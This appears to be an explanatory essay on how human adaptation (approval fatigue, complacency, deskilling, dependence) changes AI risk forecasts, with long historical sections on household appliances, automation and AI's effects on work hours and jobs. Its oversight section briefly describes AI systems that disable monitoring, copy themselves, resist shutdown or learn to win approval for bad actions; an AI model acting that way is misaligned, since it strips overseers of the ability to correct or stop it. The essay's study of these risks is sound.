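# How human behavioural adaptation changes AI risk scenarios

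## What is behavioural adaptation, and where does it enter a forecast of AI risk?

Behavioural adaptation is a lasting change in what people or organisations do because a technology has changed the costs, risks or demands they face. Road-safety researchers have studied it for decades. For example, some drivers brake later when they have better brakes. Artificial intelligence (AI) changes costs and demands too. Any forecast of how much harm AI systems might do needs a figure for how well people will check those systems, and adaptation can make that figure wrong within months.

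Suppose a programmer starts working with an AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out many steps towards a goal with little human direction at each step. The agent asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. In the first week she reads every request, and nearly all of them are harmless. By the third month she approves almost everything unread, so a forecast that assumed she would keep reading is out of date. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this "approval fatigue" among users of the company's coding agent. In a test reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), paid testers blocked a planted dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after fifty or more prompts. The test measured fading attention within one session, so it is weaker evidence for a change over three months.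 Anthropic has since adapted too, by making an automated check the default on several of its plans.

### Four forms of adaptation

The programmer's unread approvals are one form of adaptation among four, and the other three can occur without it.

People reorganise work when they take on other tasks, do more of the old ones, or use a machine where its designers did not expect it. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes a common assumption among developers, the "substitution myth", that a machine takes over one human activity and leaves the rest of the job unchanged. Highly automated systems change an air traffic controller's job to watching for deviations and taking over when something fails. Reorganisation can start with one person who runs three AI agents side by side. It goes furthest in organisations,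 which can change roles and staffing to suit the machine, and across a society it can be seen in which occupations grow.

The decline in checking happens mainly in individuals, and it can happen quickly. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* cites four-week field trials in which drivers using partial automation became more likely over the weeks to be distracted or to take their hands off the wheel, though the cars had 2017 systems with older ways of monitoring the driver. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of an automated system because it usually works, as when the programmer stops reading the agent's fixes. Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice, as when she reads a faulty fix and accepts it because the agent recommended it, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it.

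Checking AI output less is sometimes a sensible use of limited attention. The users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) looked harder when the stakes were high and let low-stakes output through. They also described lapses they had not noticed at the time, so people's own reports are a poor guide to how much they check.

Deskilling is slower than complacency and harder to undo. It means losing a skill through lack of practice, or never acquiring it because a machine does the task. Researchers measure it by how well a person does the task without automated help. A complacent programmer can find a bug once she decides to look, but a deskilled one misses it even when she looks. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes deskilling from the "out-of-the-loop" condition, in which a passive supervisor loses track of what the system is doing. Prolonged reliance can produce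 both. A briefing may fix the second, but it will not restore a lost skill. Skill decay through disuse can be measured, and *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) draws on a meta-analysis that pooled 189 data points from 53 studies. Failure to acquire a skill is harder to detect, because a profession may notice it only when the people who learned the old way retire.

Reliance is acting on a machine's output or letting it act, whether or not one could do without it. Dependence is reliance that can no longer be withdrawn quickly or without unacceptable losses. The programmer may keep every skill she had and still depend on the agent, because her employer has promised delivery dates that nobody could meet by hand. She may also lose a skill without her firm becoming dependent, if a colleague still has it. What counts for the firm is its fallback capacity, the human ability still available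 to detect errors or take over when an automated system fails. Competition spreads dependence beyond the single firm. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* thought that people who avoid AI tools would fall behind those who use them.

One technology can cause several of these adaptations at once, and not all in the same direction. *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* reports interviews with 103 drivers of Teslas, cars that can steer and brake for themselves under supervision. Drivers described changing how much they travelled, taking their eyes off the road, relying too much on the automation and losing driving skill. They also described driving less aggressively with one system and being better able to take over with the other, which they found more stressful to use. A theme needed only five mentions to count, so the interviews show that these adaptations occur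 but give little evidence of how common they are.

### Oversight, misalignment and loss of control

Human oversight means people monitoring, checking, correcting or stopping an automated system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. It adds that overseers can intervene only if they have both the understanding to recognise when action is needed and the control to carry it out. Reduced checking weakens monitoring, deskilling weakens understanding, and dependence makes stopping the system too disruptive, even for people who have the means to do it.

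Gaube and colleagues also distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers look at many cases together and redesign the system, and compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts. Oversight can fall in one of these layers without falling overall. Even within the real-time layer, different measures of oversight can conflict. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced users let the coding agent run without approval more often than newcomers do, but also interrupt it more often.

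Oversight would matter less if AI systems reliably did what people meant. A misaligned system pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers and users did not intend. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Misalignment is a property of the system, but control also depends on the people around it. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that a perfectly aligned system would stay controllable, and that people might still control a misaligned one through sufficient safety measures. Human behaviour enters the forecast largely through those measures.

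Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems, though sources set the threshold differently. Uuk and colleagues apply the term once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves it for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers both AI systems actively undermining control and people passively ceding it.

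Sudden loss of control is the more familiar picture. A system disables its monitoring, copies itself elsewhere or resists shutdown, and people find out too late. Gradual loss needs no resistance from the machine. Under competitive pressure, and with growing trust, people hand over one decision after another until the decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to intervene effectively. Here adaptation is itself the route to the outcome. In a sudden loss it sets the scene: how many permissions the system already holds, whether anybody is watching, and who could run things without it. (Active and sudden do not always coincide, since a misaligned system could wear down oversight over many months.)

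The evidence on the two pathways is uneven. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of AI systems' capabilities and tendencies and rated loss of control "weakly plausible". This rating reflects the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. They did not cover the passive, gradual pathway, for which forecasters have to rely mostly on research on automation and work.

### How adaptation changes expected harm

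A simple decomposition shows where each kind of change enters. Over a fixed period, such as a year:

expected harm = number of harmful actions attempted × share missed by checks × share that cannot be reversed × severity

"Harmful actions" include plain errors as well as misaligned behaviour. A check's catch rate is the share of harmful actions it stops, and the remainder is the miss rate, the second factor. Each later factor applies only to what the earlier ones let through, so the third is the share of *missed* harmful actions that are irreversible, and the last is the average severity of those missed, irreversible actions. This makes figures from ordinary use hard to plug in. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions through its public programming interface were irreversible, but the share among harmful actions that a check missed could be quite different. The formula also counts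 reversible harm as zero, although restoring a deleted database can take days of work.

| Factor | Adaptation that can raise it | Adaptation that can lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions attempted | More hours of use, harder tasks, careless approvals that feed into training | Keeping agents off tasks where they have failed |
| Share missed by checks | Unread approvals, lost skill | Automated checks, reviewers moved to where errors cluster |
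| Share that cannot be reversed | Wider permissions, abandoned manual procedures | Backups, staged releases, isolated workspaces |
| Severity | Agents moved into payments, hospitals or power grids | Limits on what any one agent can reach |

The effect of human behaviour is least obvious in the top row, because the number of attempts seems to depend only on the machine. Part of the effect comes from exposure. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, and at a constant rate of errors per hour, more hours mean more errors. There may also be a slower loop through training. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that developers who treat user approval as a sign of success will reward confident summaries and easily skimmed plans once overseers are tired. Later systems would then be harder to check and better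 at winning approval for bad actions. The paper presents this as a potential loop, and nobody has yet estimated its size.

Because the factors multiply, moderate changes in several of them can greatly change expected harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm's agents attempt 100 harmful actions a year, checks miss 20% of them, 5% of those missed are irreversible, and each irreversible action costs €10,000. Expected harm is €10,000 a year. Two years later, use and harmful attempts have doubled, checks miss 60%, and wider permissions have raised the irreversible share to 10%. Expected harm is now €120,000 a year, although the agents themselves haven't changed. If the firm had instead responded to a near miss by isolating its agents, cutting the irreversible share to 0.5%, expected harm would be €6,000 a year, which is less than at the start even though staff check far less than before.

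The decomposition is a poor fit for gradual loss of control. None of the delegated decisions has to be a harmful action, but each can make later harm harder to reverse. The formula can only approximate this by letting the third factor rise gradually as fallback capacity shrinks.

### Static and adaptive forecasts

A static forecast holds all four factors at the values somebody measured or assumed at the start. An adaptive forecast lets them move as people respond. Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, put the contrast into one line for road safety:

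actual change = (1 + f) × engineering change

The engineering change is the improvement expected if road users don't change their behaviour, and f measures their response. A static forecast sets f to zero. At f = −0.5, the response cancels half the expected benefit, at −1 it cancels all of it, and below −1 the safety measure does net harm. When f is positive, people become more careful and the measure works better than expected.

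The cases Evans collected span most of this range. In one experiment, faster acceleration gave drivers an extra 0.50 seconds of safety margin when crossing in front of an oncoming car, but they used up 0.37 seconds of it by accepting shorter gaps, so f was about −0.74. A forecaster expected anti-lock brakes to cut severe crashes in Germany by 10 to 15%. When researchers randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with and without them, the total number of crashes did not change, although the mix shifted towards milder ones. In another study, pedestrians using painted crossings were struck about twice as often as those using unpainted ones. For compulsory seat belts, Evans placed f between −0.1 and 0.2, close enough to zero that the static forecast was adequate.

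Many writers call all of this risk compensation, meaning that people take more risk, or less care, because a safeguard makes an activity feel safer. Evans objected to using the term so generally because it implies both the direction of the response and its cause. He also observed that f should be very close to zero when most people are unaware of the change, as with reinforcing beams inside car doors. By the same reasoning, a check that runs in the background on an AI agent should provoke less adaptation than an on-screen prompt, though this is an inference from cars.

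Epidemic forecasting goes further by including people's response in the model. *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (Hong, Das and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the infection rate by (1 − x), where x is the share of people keeping their distance. That share tends to rise and fall with infections, which can produce repeated waves. Fixing x at zero gives the ordinary seasonal model. The adaptive version made better short- to medium-term forecasts on hospital data from four US states.

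Their survey of the field reports that behavioural parameters are hard to estimate early in an outbreak, and that different accounts of behaviour can fit the same data about equally well while implying different epidemics. A review of Covid-19 models that included behaviour found that 68% had been fitted to observed data, but the forecasts of only 25% had been compared with what happened. AI forecasters are in a similar position to modellers early in an outbreak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that short-term adjustment to a new tool is difficult to distinguish from a persistent shift, and that little long-term research exists.

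Some expect the problem to fade as people learn when to trust agents, much as they learned with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. For forecasting, it remains to be shown whether changes in human behaviour are large enough to stand out against uncertainty about the AI systems, fast enough to take hold before the next system or safeguard arrives, and predictable enough to include in a forecast.

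## Did household machines reduce housework?

Household appliances show how large such changes in behaviour can be. Between 1900 and 1960 most American homes acquired electricity, running water and a washing machine. Yet full-time housewives in 1965 worked about as long at home as those of the 1920s, even though the time saved on chores would have suggested a steep fall in housework. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan offered an explanation in *More Work for Mother* (1983), but economists have since disputed both her explanation and the estimates of hours worked.

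### Cowan's argument

In *The "Industrial Revolution" in the Home*, Cowan (1976) accepts that machines made individual tasks lighter, but she distinguishes effort from time because a machine can save one without the other. Electric washers of the 1920s, for example, made washday less exhausting but not much shorter. Cowan describes washers that could neither run through their cycles alone nor spin the clothes dry, so the housewife had to stand by, stop and start the machine, add soap and feed the wet clothes through a wringer.

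Later machines did save time on each load, but part of that time went into meeting higher standards. In *Less Work For Mother?*, an Invention & Technology article that restates the book's case, Cowan recalls that families used to beat their rugs outside twice a year. Families with vacuum cleaners cleaned their rugs every week, and sometimes every day. Many also had more floor to clean, because they bought the vacuum cleaner around the time they moved to a larger home.

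Other people were also doing less of the housework. The number of American household servants fell from 1.85 million in 1910 to 1.41 million in 1920, while the number of households grew from 20.3 to 24.4 million. In homes that had employed a maid, the wife now vacuumed the floors the maid used to sweep. According to the book, husbands' and children's old chores, such as chopping wood, also disappeared, which left the wife with most of the remaining work.

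Some tasks moved from businesses to housewives. Once families had cars, grocers and butchers stopped delivering and doctors stopped making house calls, so housewives did the driving instead.

Laundry brings most of this together. Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu (2005), in *Engines of Liberation*, who reach a very different conclusion from Cowan's, describe a test on 12 farm wives in 1945–46. One of them, a Mrs Verett, needed about 4 hours to wash a 38-pound load without electrical equipment and another 4.5 hours to iron it. With an electric washer, dryer and iron and a supply of hot water, she took 41 minutes and 1.75 hours. Her total fell from 8.5 hours to about 2.4, a saving of 71%. (She had used a gas-powered washer before, so a woman with only a scrubboard might have saved more.)

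Average laundry time did not fall. Cowan puts it at 5.8 hours a week in 1925 and 6.2 in 1964. Before the electric washer, many families, including some very poor ones, had paid a laundress or sent their washing to a commercial laundry. A machine at home was cheaper because the wife who ran it was unpaid. People also began to wear clean clothes more often. Men gave up detachable collars and cuffs, so the whole shirt needed washing, and teenagers changed their underwear every day instead of every weekend. By the 1980s, on Cowan's rough estimate, a housewife was washing ten times the weight of laundry that her mother had. At Mrs Verett's rates, three and a half times as much laundry would have been enough to use up the time the machine saved.

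### Why standards rose

Larger homes and easier washing explain some of the rise in standards. Mokyr (2000), in *Why was there more Work for Mother?*, argues that standards also rose because people learned how disease spreads, a cause that has little to do with machines.

Mokyr's model assumes that a housewife keeps working until another hour of housework is worth no more to her than an hour of leisure. If she comes to believe that scrubbing floors and cooking carefully will protect her children from infection, she values housework more and does more of it, even with the same equipment. Mokyr traces this belief to nineteenth-century science. Statisticians linked dirt to illness, and in the 1850s John Snow and William Budd discovered that water carried cholera and typhoid. Education and propaganda then spread the belief to ordinary households. He allows that some may have cleaned more than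 their health required.

Mokyr concedes that nobody can directly measure what housewives believed in 1900, so his argument relies on timing and on what reformers were telling people. It does suggest that the extra housework had a real benefit. Mokyr and Stein conclude that household decisions deserve much of the credit for the increase in life expectancy, alongside the work of scientists, doctors and officials.

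### What the time diaries record

Much of the evidence on hours comes from studies of how women spent their time, funded under a 1925 US law, the Purnell Act. More than 3,000 housewives, many of them on farms, kept a diary of everything they did for seven days. The sociologist Joann Vanek compared twelve of these studies with a 1965 survey. In *Time Spent in Housework* (Scientific American, 1974), she reported that women without paid jobs spent as much time on housework as women had some fifty years earlier, while women with jobs spent less. Mokyr gives her figures as 55 hours a week for women without jobs and 26 for women with them.

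Critics objected that the early diarists were not typical. They may have had fewer children than other farm families, or higher status, and the busiest women may have been too busy to keep a diary. *Time Spent in Home Production in the 20th Century* (Ramey, 2008) answers the last objection with evidence that busy people are more likely to respond to such surveys, but the other objections required new estimates.

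Ramey started from a study of Oregon housewives in the 1920s. The individual diaries were no longer available, but the study had published hundreds of tables that broke the results down by family type. From 25 of these groups, covering 442 women, she estimated how a housewife's hours depended on her circumstances:

weekly hours = 44.1 + 1.9 × number of children + 16.9 if the youngest is under one + 6.9 if the youngest is one to five + 6.1 if she never attended high school

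Whether a home had electricity and plumbing made no measurable difference to hours of housework, so Ramey dropped it from the equation. She then put in census averages for each decade. With the larger families and shorter schooling of 1900, the equation gives 58 hours a week for married women without jobs, compared with 52.5 for 1960.

Because the equation stays fixed, the estimated decline from 1900 to 1960 can come only from family composition and schooling, so the method can't show any effect of machines. That effect can be checked by comparing the equation's predictions with data from after the machines arrived. In 1965 the first comparable national survey found 51.8 hours, very close to the prediction. Ramey also did the reverse, using an equation fitted to the 1965 data to predict hours for the Oregon women. It predicted 51.8 hours, and they had actually spent 52.7. There is much less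 data to check against for the years before the 1920s. One survey of 60 fairly prosperous Pennsylvania families in 1912–14 found 56 hours, but most of the housewives were estimating from memory.

The early figures for everybody else are weaker. For married women with jobs, Ramey relied on surveys of 69 women in 1935 and 53 in 1952. For employed men in 1900, she used three hours a week, which is what wives recorded for their husbands in the 1920s. From 1965 onwards, all the figures for adults up to age 64 come from national samples.

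| Hours of housework per week | 1900 | 1965 | 1975 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women aged 18–64 | 46.8 | 40.9 | 32.1 | 29.3 |
| Men aged 18–64 | 3.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 | 16.8 |
| Everyone aged 18–64 | 24.7 | 26.5 | 22.5 | 23.2 |
| Whole population, including children | 16.4 | 18.4 | 16.8 | 18.5 |

Over the twentieth century, women's housework fell by almost 18 hours a week and men's rose by 13. Half of the women's decline came in the ten years after 1965, when electricity, running water and washing machines were already common. The rise in men's hours also limits Cowan's claim that husbands stopped doing housework. They may have done so in the nineteenth century, which these figures do not cover, but in the twentieth they slowly took on more of it.

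The slight rise in housework per head of population deserves less weight than it often gets. Children do about four hours of housework a week, and their share of the population fell from 40% to 25%, which raises the average even if nobody does any more. Among people aged 18 to 64, hours fell slightly. Ramey also tried assuming that men and other groups of women did more housework in 1900, which added 2.6 hours to that year's average for this age group. Adding that much to the 1900 average for the whole population would remove most of the rise per head, but the result would still be nothing like the collapse that Mrs Verett's timings might suggest.

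### The case that appliances freed women

Greenwood and colleagues think that appliances did much to move married women into paid work. In their economic model, households decide when to buy the new machines, which keep getting cheaper, and whether the wife should take a job. Women's labour force participation in the model rises by 51 percentage points over the century. Appliances alone account for 28 of those points, and the narrowing gender pay gap accounts for only 10. Much of the rest comes from the two combined, because women with less housework respond more readily to better pay.

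In the main version of the model, however, housework takes a fixed, smaller number of hours once a household buys the machines, so rising standards cannot use up the time saved. In a more flexible version, appliances still account for slightly more than half of the observed rise. Ramey replies with a simpler model in which cheaper appliances can shift time towards paid work, away from it, or not at all, depending on how easily machines replace labour in the home. Her data show no clear link between the price of appliances relative to wages and the balance between paid work and housework.

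Greenwood and colleagues cite a drop in housework from 58 hours a week per household in 1900 to 18 in 1975, and *The Household Equipment Revolution* (Adamopoulou, Greenwood and Guner, 2024) still uses both figures. The series comes from the economist Stanley Lebergott, and Ramey found two errors behind his early estimates. He had taken one set of hours from the wrong table of the Pennsylvania survey, which gave 102 hours a week for everyone in the household, including hired help, compared with 56 for the housewife alone. His other source was the activist Charlotte Perkins Gilman, who had assumed her numbers for a hypothetical example. Ramey's own figure for married housewives in 1900 is also 58 hours, but it includes childcare, shopping and managing the household, which Lebergott's series leaves out.

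Better data also show large declines if only core chores are counted. In *Housework now takes much less time*, Gershuny and Harms (2016) compared the original farm diaries, many of which had turned up in the US National Archives, with modern ones. They found that rural women's cooking and cleaning declined steadily over the 85 years after the farm diaries, though more childcare and shopping offset part of the decline. They attribute most of these shifts to changed behaviour, partly reflecting the spread of labour-saving technology, rather than to smaller families or paid jobs. In *Is Anyone Doing the Housework?*, Bianchi, Milkie and colleagues (2000) also leave out childcare and shopping, and find a steady fall since 1965 among women both in and out of paid work.

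Ramey's breakdown shows how time spent on the core chores could fall while total housework stayed about the same. Town housewives spent about 41 hours a week on cooking, cleaning and clothes in the 1920s, and 33 in 1965. Over the same period, the time spent on caring for people, shopping, travel and household management grew from under 12 hours to almost 19. Gershuny and Harms present their result as a refutation of Vanek. It does refute her over the full 85 years, but her claim about total hours holds for the period up to 1965.

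### Employed women, housewives and the average

Ramey estimates that between 1900 and 1965 the weekly housework of women without jobs fell only from 54.9 hours to 51.6, while that of employed women rose from 14.3 hours to 26.8. In 1900 most employed women were single and lived with their families or in boarding houses, where somebody else cooked and cleaned, but by the 1960s most were or had been married.

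The average for all women nevertheless fell by six hours, because employed women did much less housework and their share of all women rose from 20% to about 40%. Had that share stayed at 20%, the average in 1965 would have been 46.6 hours, almost the same as in 1900. Researchers can therefore correctly find little change before 1965 among housewives and a clear fall among all women.

The decline after 1965 reflects more than a change in the mix of women. Married women without jobs cut their housework by eight hours a week in ten years, and seven of those hours remain after Ramey allows for family composition and education. Clothing care fell the most. She wonders whether polyester, dishwashers and frozen dinners had more effect than washing machines and vacuum cleaners, but also mentions the contraceptive pill and the women's movement as possible causes.

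The gap between the two groups does not show whether women do less housework because they have jobs or take jobs because their homes need less work. Cowan's position is closer to that of Greenwood and colleagues than the titles suggest. She thinks most women took jobs because they needed the money, but that machines let them hold a job and run a home without ruining their health. She gives vaccines and antibiotics similar credit, since a child with pneumonia had once needed months of nursing.

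### Where the saved time went

There is firm evidence that housework shifted from women to men, and from cooking and clothes to children and shopping. Paid servants also nearly vanished, with their work falling from eight hours a week per household in 1900 to one by 1950. Housework output almost certainly rose, because families put in similar hours with far more equipment, but Ramey infers this rather than measuring it.

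Machines do save labour. If Mrs Verett's timings were typical, the laundry that took 6.2 hours a week in 1964 would have taken about 22 by the old methods. Households could have kept their old standards and used the time saved for leisure, but they mostly chose cleaner clothes or took over work they had previously paid others to do.

A static forecast based on Mrs Verett would have been a 71% fall in laundry time, but the average rose by about 7%. In Evans's formula for road safety, that makes f roughly −1.1, meaning that people's response cancelled all of the expected saving and slightly more. That figure covers only housewives. Including the hours of the laundresses and laundry workers whom the machines displaced would bring f closer to zero, but nobody has measured by how much. Similarly, timing an AI agent on today's tasks gives the saving per task, but the total saving also depends on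 how many more tasks people hand over and whose hours the forecaster counts.

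## Have machines reduced paid work, and is AI doing so now?

Machines have eliminated some occupations and shortened the working week, but in the United States they have not so far reduced paid employment as a whole. A housewife could decide how to use the time her washing machine saved, but in paid work employers decide whether to cut staff, shorten hours or produce more. Their choice depends largely on whether customers will buy the extra output.

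### The rebound condition

The same arithmetic applies in every industry:

total labour = output × labour per unit of output

If a machine halves the labour needed per unit, total labour rises only if output more than doubles. In general, if a machine saves a share s of the labour per unit, output has to grow by more than a factor of 1/(1 − s) for total labour to rise. To keep total labour the same, output has to grow by about 11% after a 10% saving and tenfold after a 90% saving.

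Output usually grows because the product gets cheaper, but labour is only part of a product's cost. If wages make up half of a firm's costs, halving the labour per unit lowers the cost per unit by a quarter. Even if the firm passes on the whole saving, customers would have to respond to a 25% price cut by buying twice as much for employment to stay the same.

The idea that using a resource more efficiently can increase its consumption goes back to the economist William Stanley Jevons. In *The Coal Question* (1865), he called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to expect economical use of coal to reduce consumption. He thought efficiency would help the economy expand, and that the larger economy would burn more coal than before. He was opposing the optimistic view, quoted in Monthly Review, that people could get many times more useful work out of coal while burning no more of it.

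Economists now call this the Jevons paradox. According to *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014), John Maynard Keynes found Jevons's argument about coal consumption "over-strained and exaggerated". Jevons stated the paradox as a rule, but it doesn't always hold. Although some extra use, or rebound, is common, total use rises only when output grows past the break-even point.

### Weavers, tellers and telephone operators

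Bessen (2015) recounts in *Toil and Technology* that power looms automated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of factory weaving jobs rose. If hours per job stayed the same, output must have grown more than fiftyfold. Competition pushed prices down, and demand for cloth rose sharply. The job count leaves out people who used to weave at home, so it probably overstates the growth in weaving work as a whole.

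It is less clear whether cash machines reduced the number of bank tellers. American banks began installing the machines in the 1970s and sped up in the mid-1990s. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers in an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13. Branches had become cheaper to run, so banks competing for customers opened more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Bessen concludes that teller jobs did not disappear. However, his figures imply that the number of urban tellers fell by about 7%, because banks needed 54% more branches to keep the number the same. Growth outside the cities may have made up the difference.

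The tellers' work also changed, as they handled less cash and spent more time with customers, especially small businesses, to whom they could sell loans and other services. Bessen gives a second reason why the jobs survived, which is that the tellers' remaining tasks became more valuable.

Teller jobs fared worse under online banking. The United States had about 502,700 tellers in 2016. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* puts the number at 339,200 in 2025, about a third lower, and projects a further 13% fall by 2035. Customers who can deposit a cheque by phone visit branches less, so banks have been closing them. Cash machines had reduced the labour each branch needed, which encouraged banks to open more branches, and that growth protected teller jobs. Online banking reduced the need for branches themselves, so a forecast extrapolated from 2004 would have missed the fall in teller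 jobs.

Telephone operators, who once made up more than half the workforce of AT&T, the largest American company for most of the twentieth century, lost their jobs more directly. An automatic switch connects calls without an operator, so even a huge increase in calls creates almost no work for operators. If a machine saves 98% of the labour per unit, output must rise fiftyfold to preserve employment, and if it saves 99.9%, output must rise a thousandfold.

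Automation eliminated most telephone operator jobs, which young women had largely filled. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared American cities that adopted automatic switching at different times. They found that later generations of young women were as likely to have a job as earlier ones, because clerical and service work grew, including some new kinds of job. Existing operators did worse, which total employment figures alone would not show. Ten years later, they were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work.

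The change was also slow. Inventors had developed mechanical switching in the 1880s, but AT&T started to adopt it only in the late 1910s. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, estimate that the whole process took nearly a century. People entering the workforce therefore had decades to choose other work.

### Shorter hours

An industry can keep all its workers and still use less labour if each one works fewer hours. American factory workers worked about 60 hours a week in the late nineteenth century and about 40 by the middle of the twentieth. Rising productivity made this affordable, since people could earn more in less time, but the change was not automatic. Unions campaigned for the eight-hour day, and from 1938 federal law required many employers to pay extra for overtime.

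Jevons's argument about coal fits labour badly because workers value free time. The economist Alexander Bick describes the trend since the industrial revolution in the St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* (2025): "We have become richer and are working less."

### Do people who use AI work less?

Bick and two colleagues surveyed American workers and found that users of generative AI reported saving 5.4% of their working hours, or about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. A third of those who used it every day reported saving at least four hours a week.

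By the rebound condition, users would need to produce only 5.7% more to fill the time they save. Bick expects something like this to happen. Some workers may be using the spare time to ease off for now, but he thinks firms will eventually notice and expect more output.

Marginal Revolution's *AI and time allocation* (2025) quotes a summary of a study of 6,000 workers by Eleanor Wiske Dillon and three colleagues. Half the workers received an AI tool inside the software they already used for email, documents and meetings. Those who used it spent 3 fewer hours a week on email (25% less). The reduction was 1.4 hours across everyone with access, including people who didn't use the tool. Time in meetings did not change significantly. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people can change their email habits alone, while changing meetings takes coordination. The drop in email time doesn't show whether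 anyone worked fewer hours overall.

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied an American technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. They observed work on site two days a week, followed internal messages and held more than 40 interviews. The company paid for AI subscriptions but did not require anyone to use them. Their Harvard Business Review article, *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, describes employees who worked faster, took on more kinds of task and spread their work over more of the day, often without being asked.

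Product managers and designers began to write code. People sent prompts over lunch, or just before leaving their desks so that the AI could work while they were away. Some ran several agents at once. As colleagues saw the faster pace, they came to expect it. One engineer had assumed that AI would let people work less, but found that "you just work the same amount or even more".

The study is good evidence that saved time can turn into extra work, but not of how often this happens, because it covers one company in an industry that is unusually keen on AI and has no comparison group. Ye told Laura Counts, in an interview for Berkeley's business school, that constant switching and less rest can impair judgement and increase errors over time. This is a reasonable concern, but the published account gives no error counts.

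Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, look for the same pattern nationally. They use the American Time Use Survey, in which people report what they did the previous day in 15-minute intervals. Their main sample has 124,385 respondents from 2004 to 2023 and excludes the technology sector. They compared 2022 with 2023 to see what changed after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and ranked occupations by how much of the work generative AI could help with. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of this ranking corresponded to an extra 3.75 hours of work a week and 3.85 fewer hours of leisure.

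Over the full twenty years, with a broader measure that matches AI patents to job descriptions, the same step up the ranking corresponded to 2.25 extra hours. Counting only changes within occupations reduced this to about 1.15 hours. The difference suggests that part of the larger figure reflects the kinds of job AI affects, which may have had long hours anyway.

The ChatGPT estimate looks too large to be the effect of using the tool. Bick and his colleagues found that just under 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2024, at work or at home. Even if the more exposed occupations already had 40 percentage points more users than the less exposed ones in 2023, each user would have had to work more than nine extra hours a week to produce the gap. The estimate probably includes the effects of other changes in 2023, since the diaries don't record whether people used AI.

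Over the full period, the extra hours were greater where workers had little bargaining power and where strong competition led firms to pass the gains on to customers. This fits the history of the 40-hour week, which workers won partly by bargaining. Jiang and colleagues also found longer hours in jobs where workers' activity is easier to monitor with AI, after many of those jobs became remote in 2020. Some of the extra work may therefore come from closer supervision by employers rather than from AI saving time.

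Workers can save time on tasks and still work longer days, because they can finish each email sooner but take on enough new work to stay late. The studies disagree more on how much of the saved time goes to new work. Bick allows that some workers are taking the time as slack, while Ranganathan and Ye saw very little slack at their company. Nobody has yet measured how much time workers save on particular tasks and then tracked the same workers' total hours over several years.

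### Has AI reduced the number of jobs?

American payroll records show no general loss of jobs to AI, but a growing gap among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

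Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment in the more exposed occupations therefore ended about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap arose mostly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed those they had. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI mostly to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where they use it mostly to assist their own work.

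Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. But it has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain from 2022 onwards. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year, so other causes may also have contributed.

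Jiang and colleagues found little connection between AI exposure and the number of jobs, but their data end in 2023 and they did not focus on new entrants. They also found, with weaker statistical support, that hours rose more among younger workers than older ones. A firm could hire fewer graduates and get more hours from those it does hire. Determining whether AI has reduced total labour therefore requires both headcount and hours for the same group of workers, and these studies each supply mainly one of the two.

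Call centres are more like the case of the telephone operators, because a chatbot can handle some enquiries from start to finish. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), from the workforce data company Revelio Labs, puts worldwide headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of Revelio's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight show headcount lower than a year earlier. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT came out, then fell behind. The timing suggests that AI played a part but doesn't prove it, because companies were also cutting costs in other ways.

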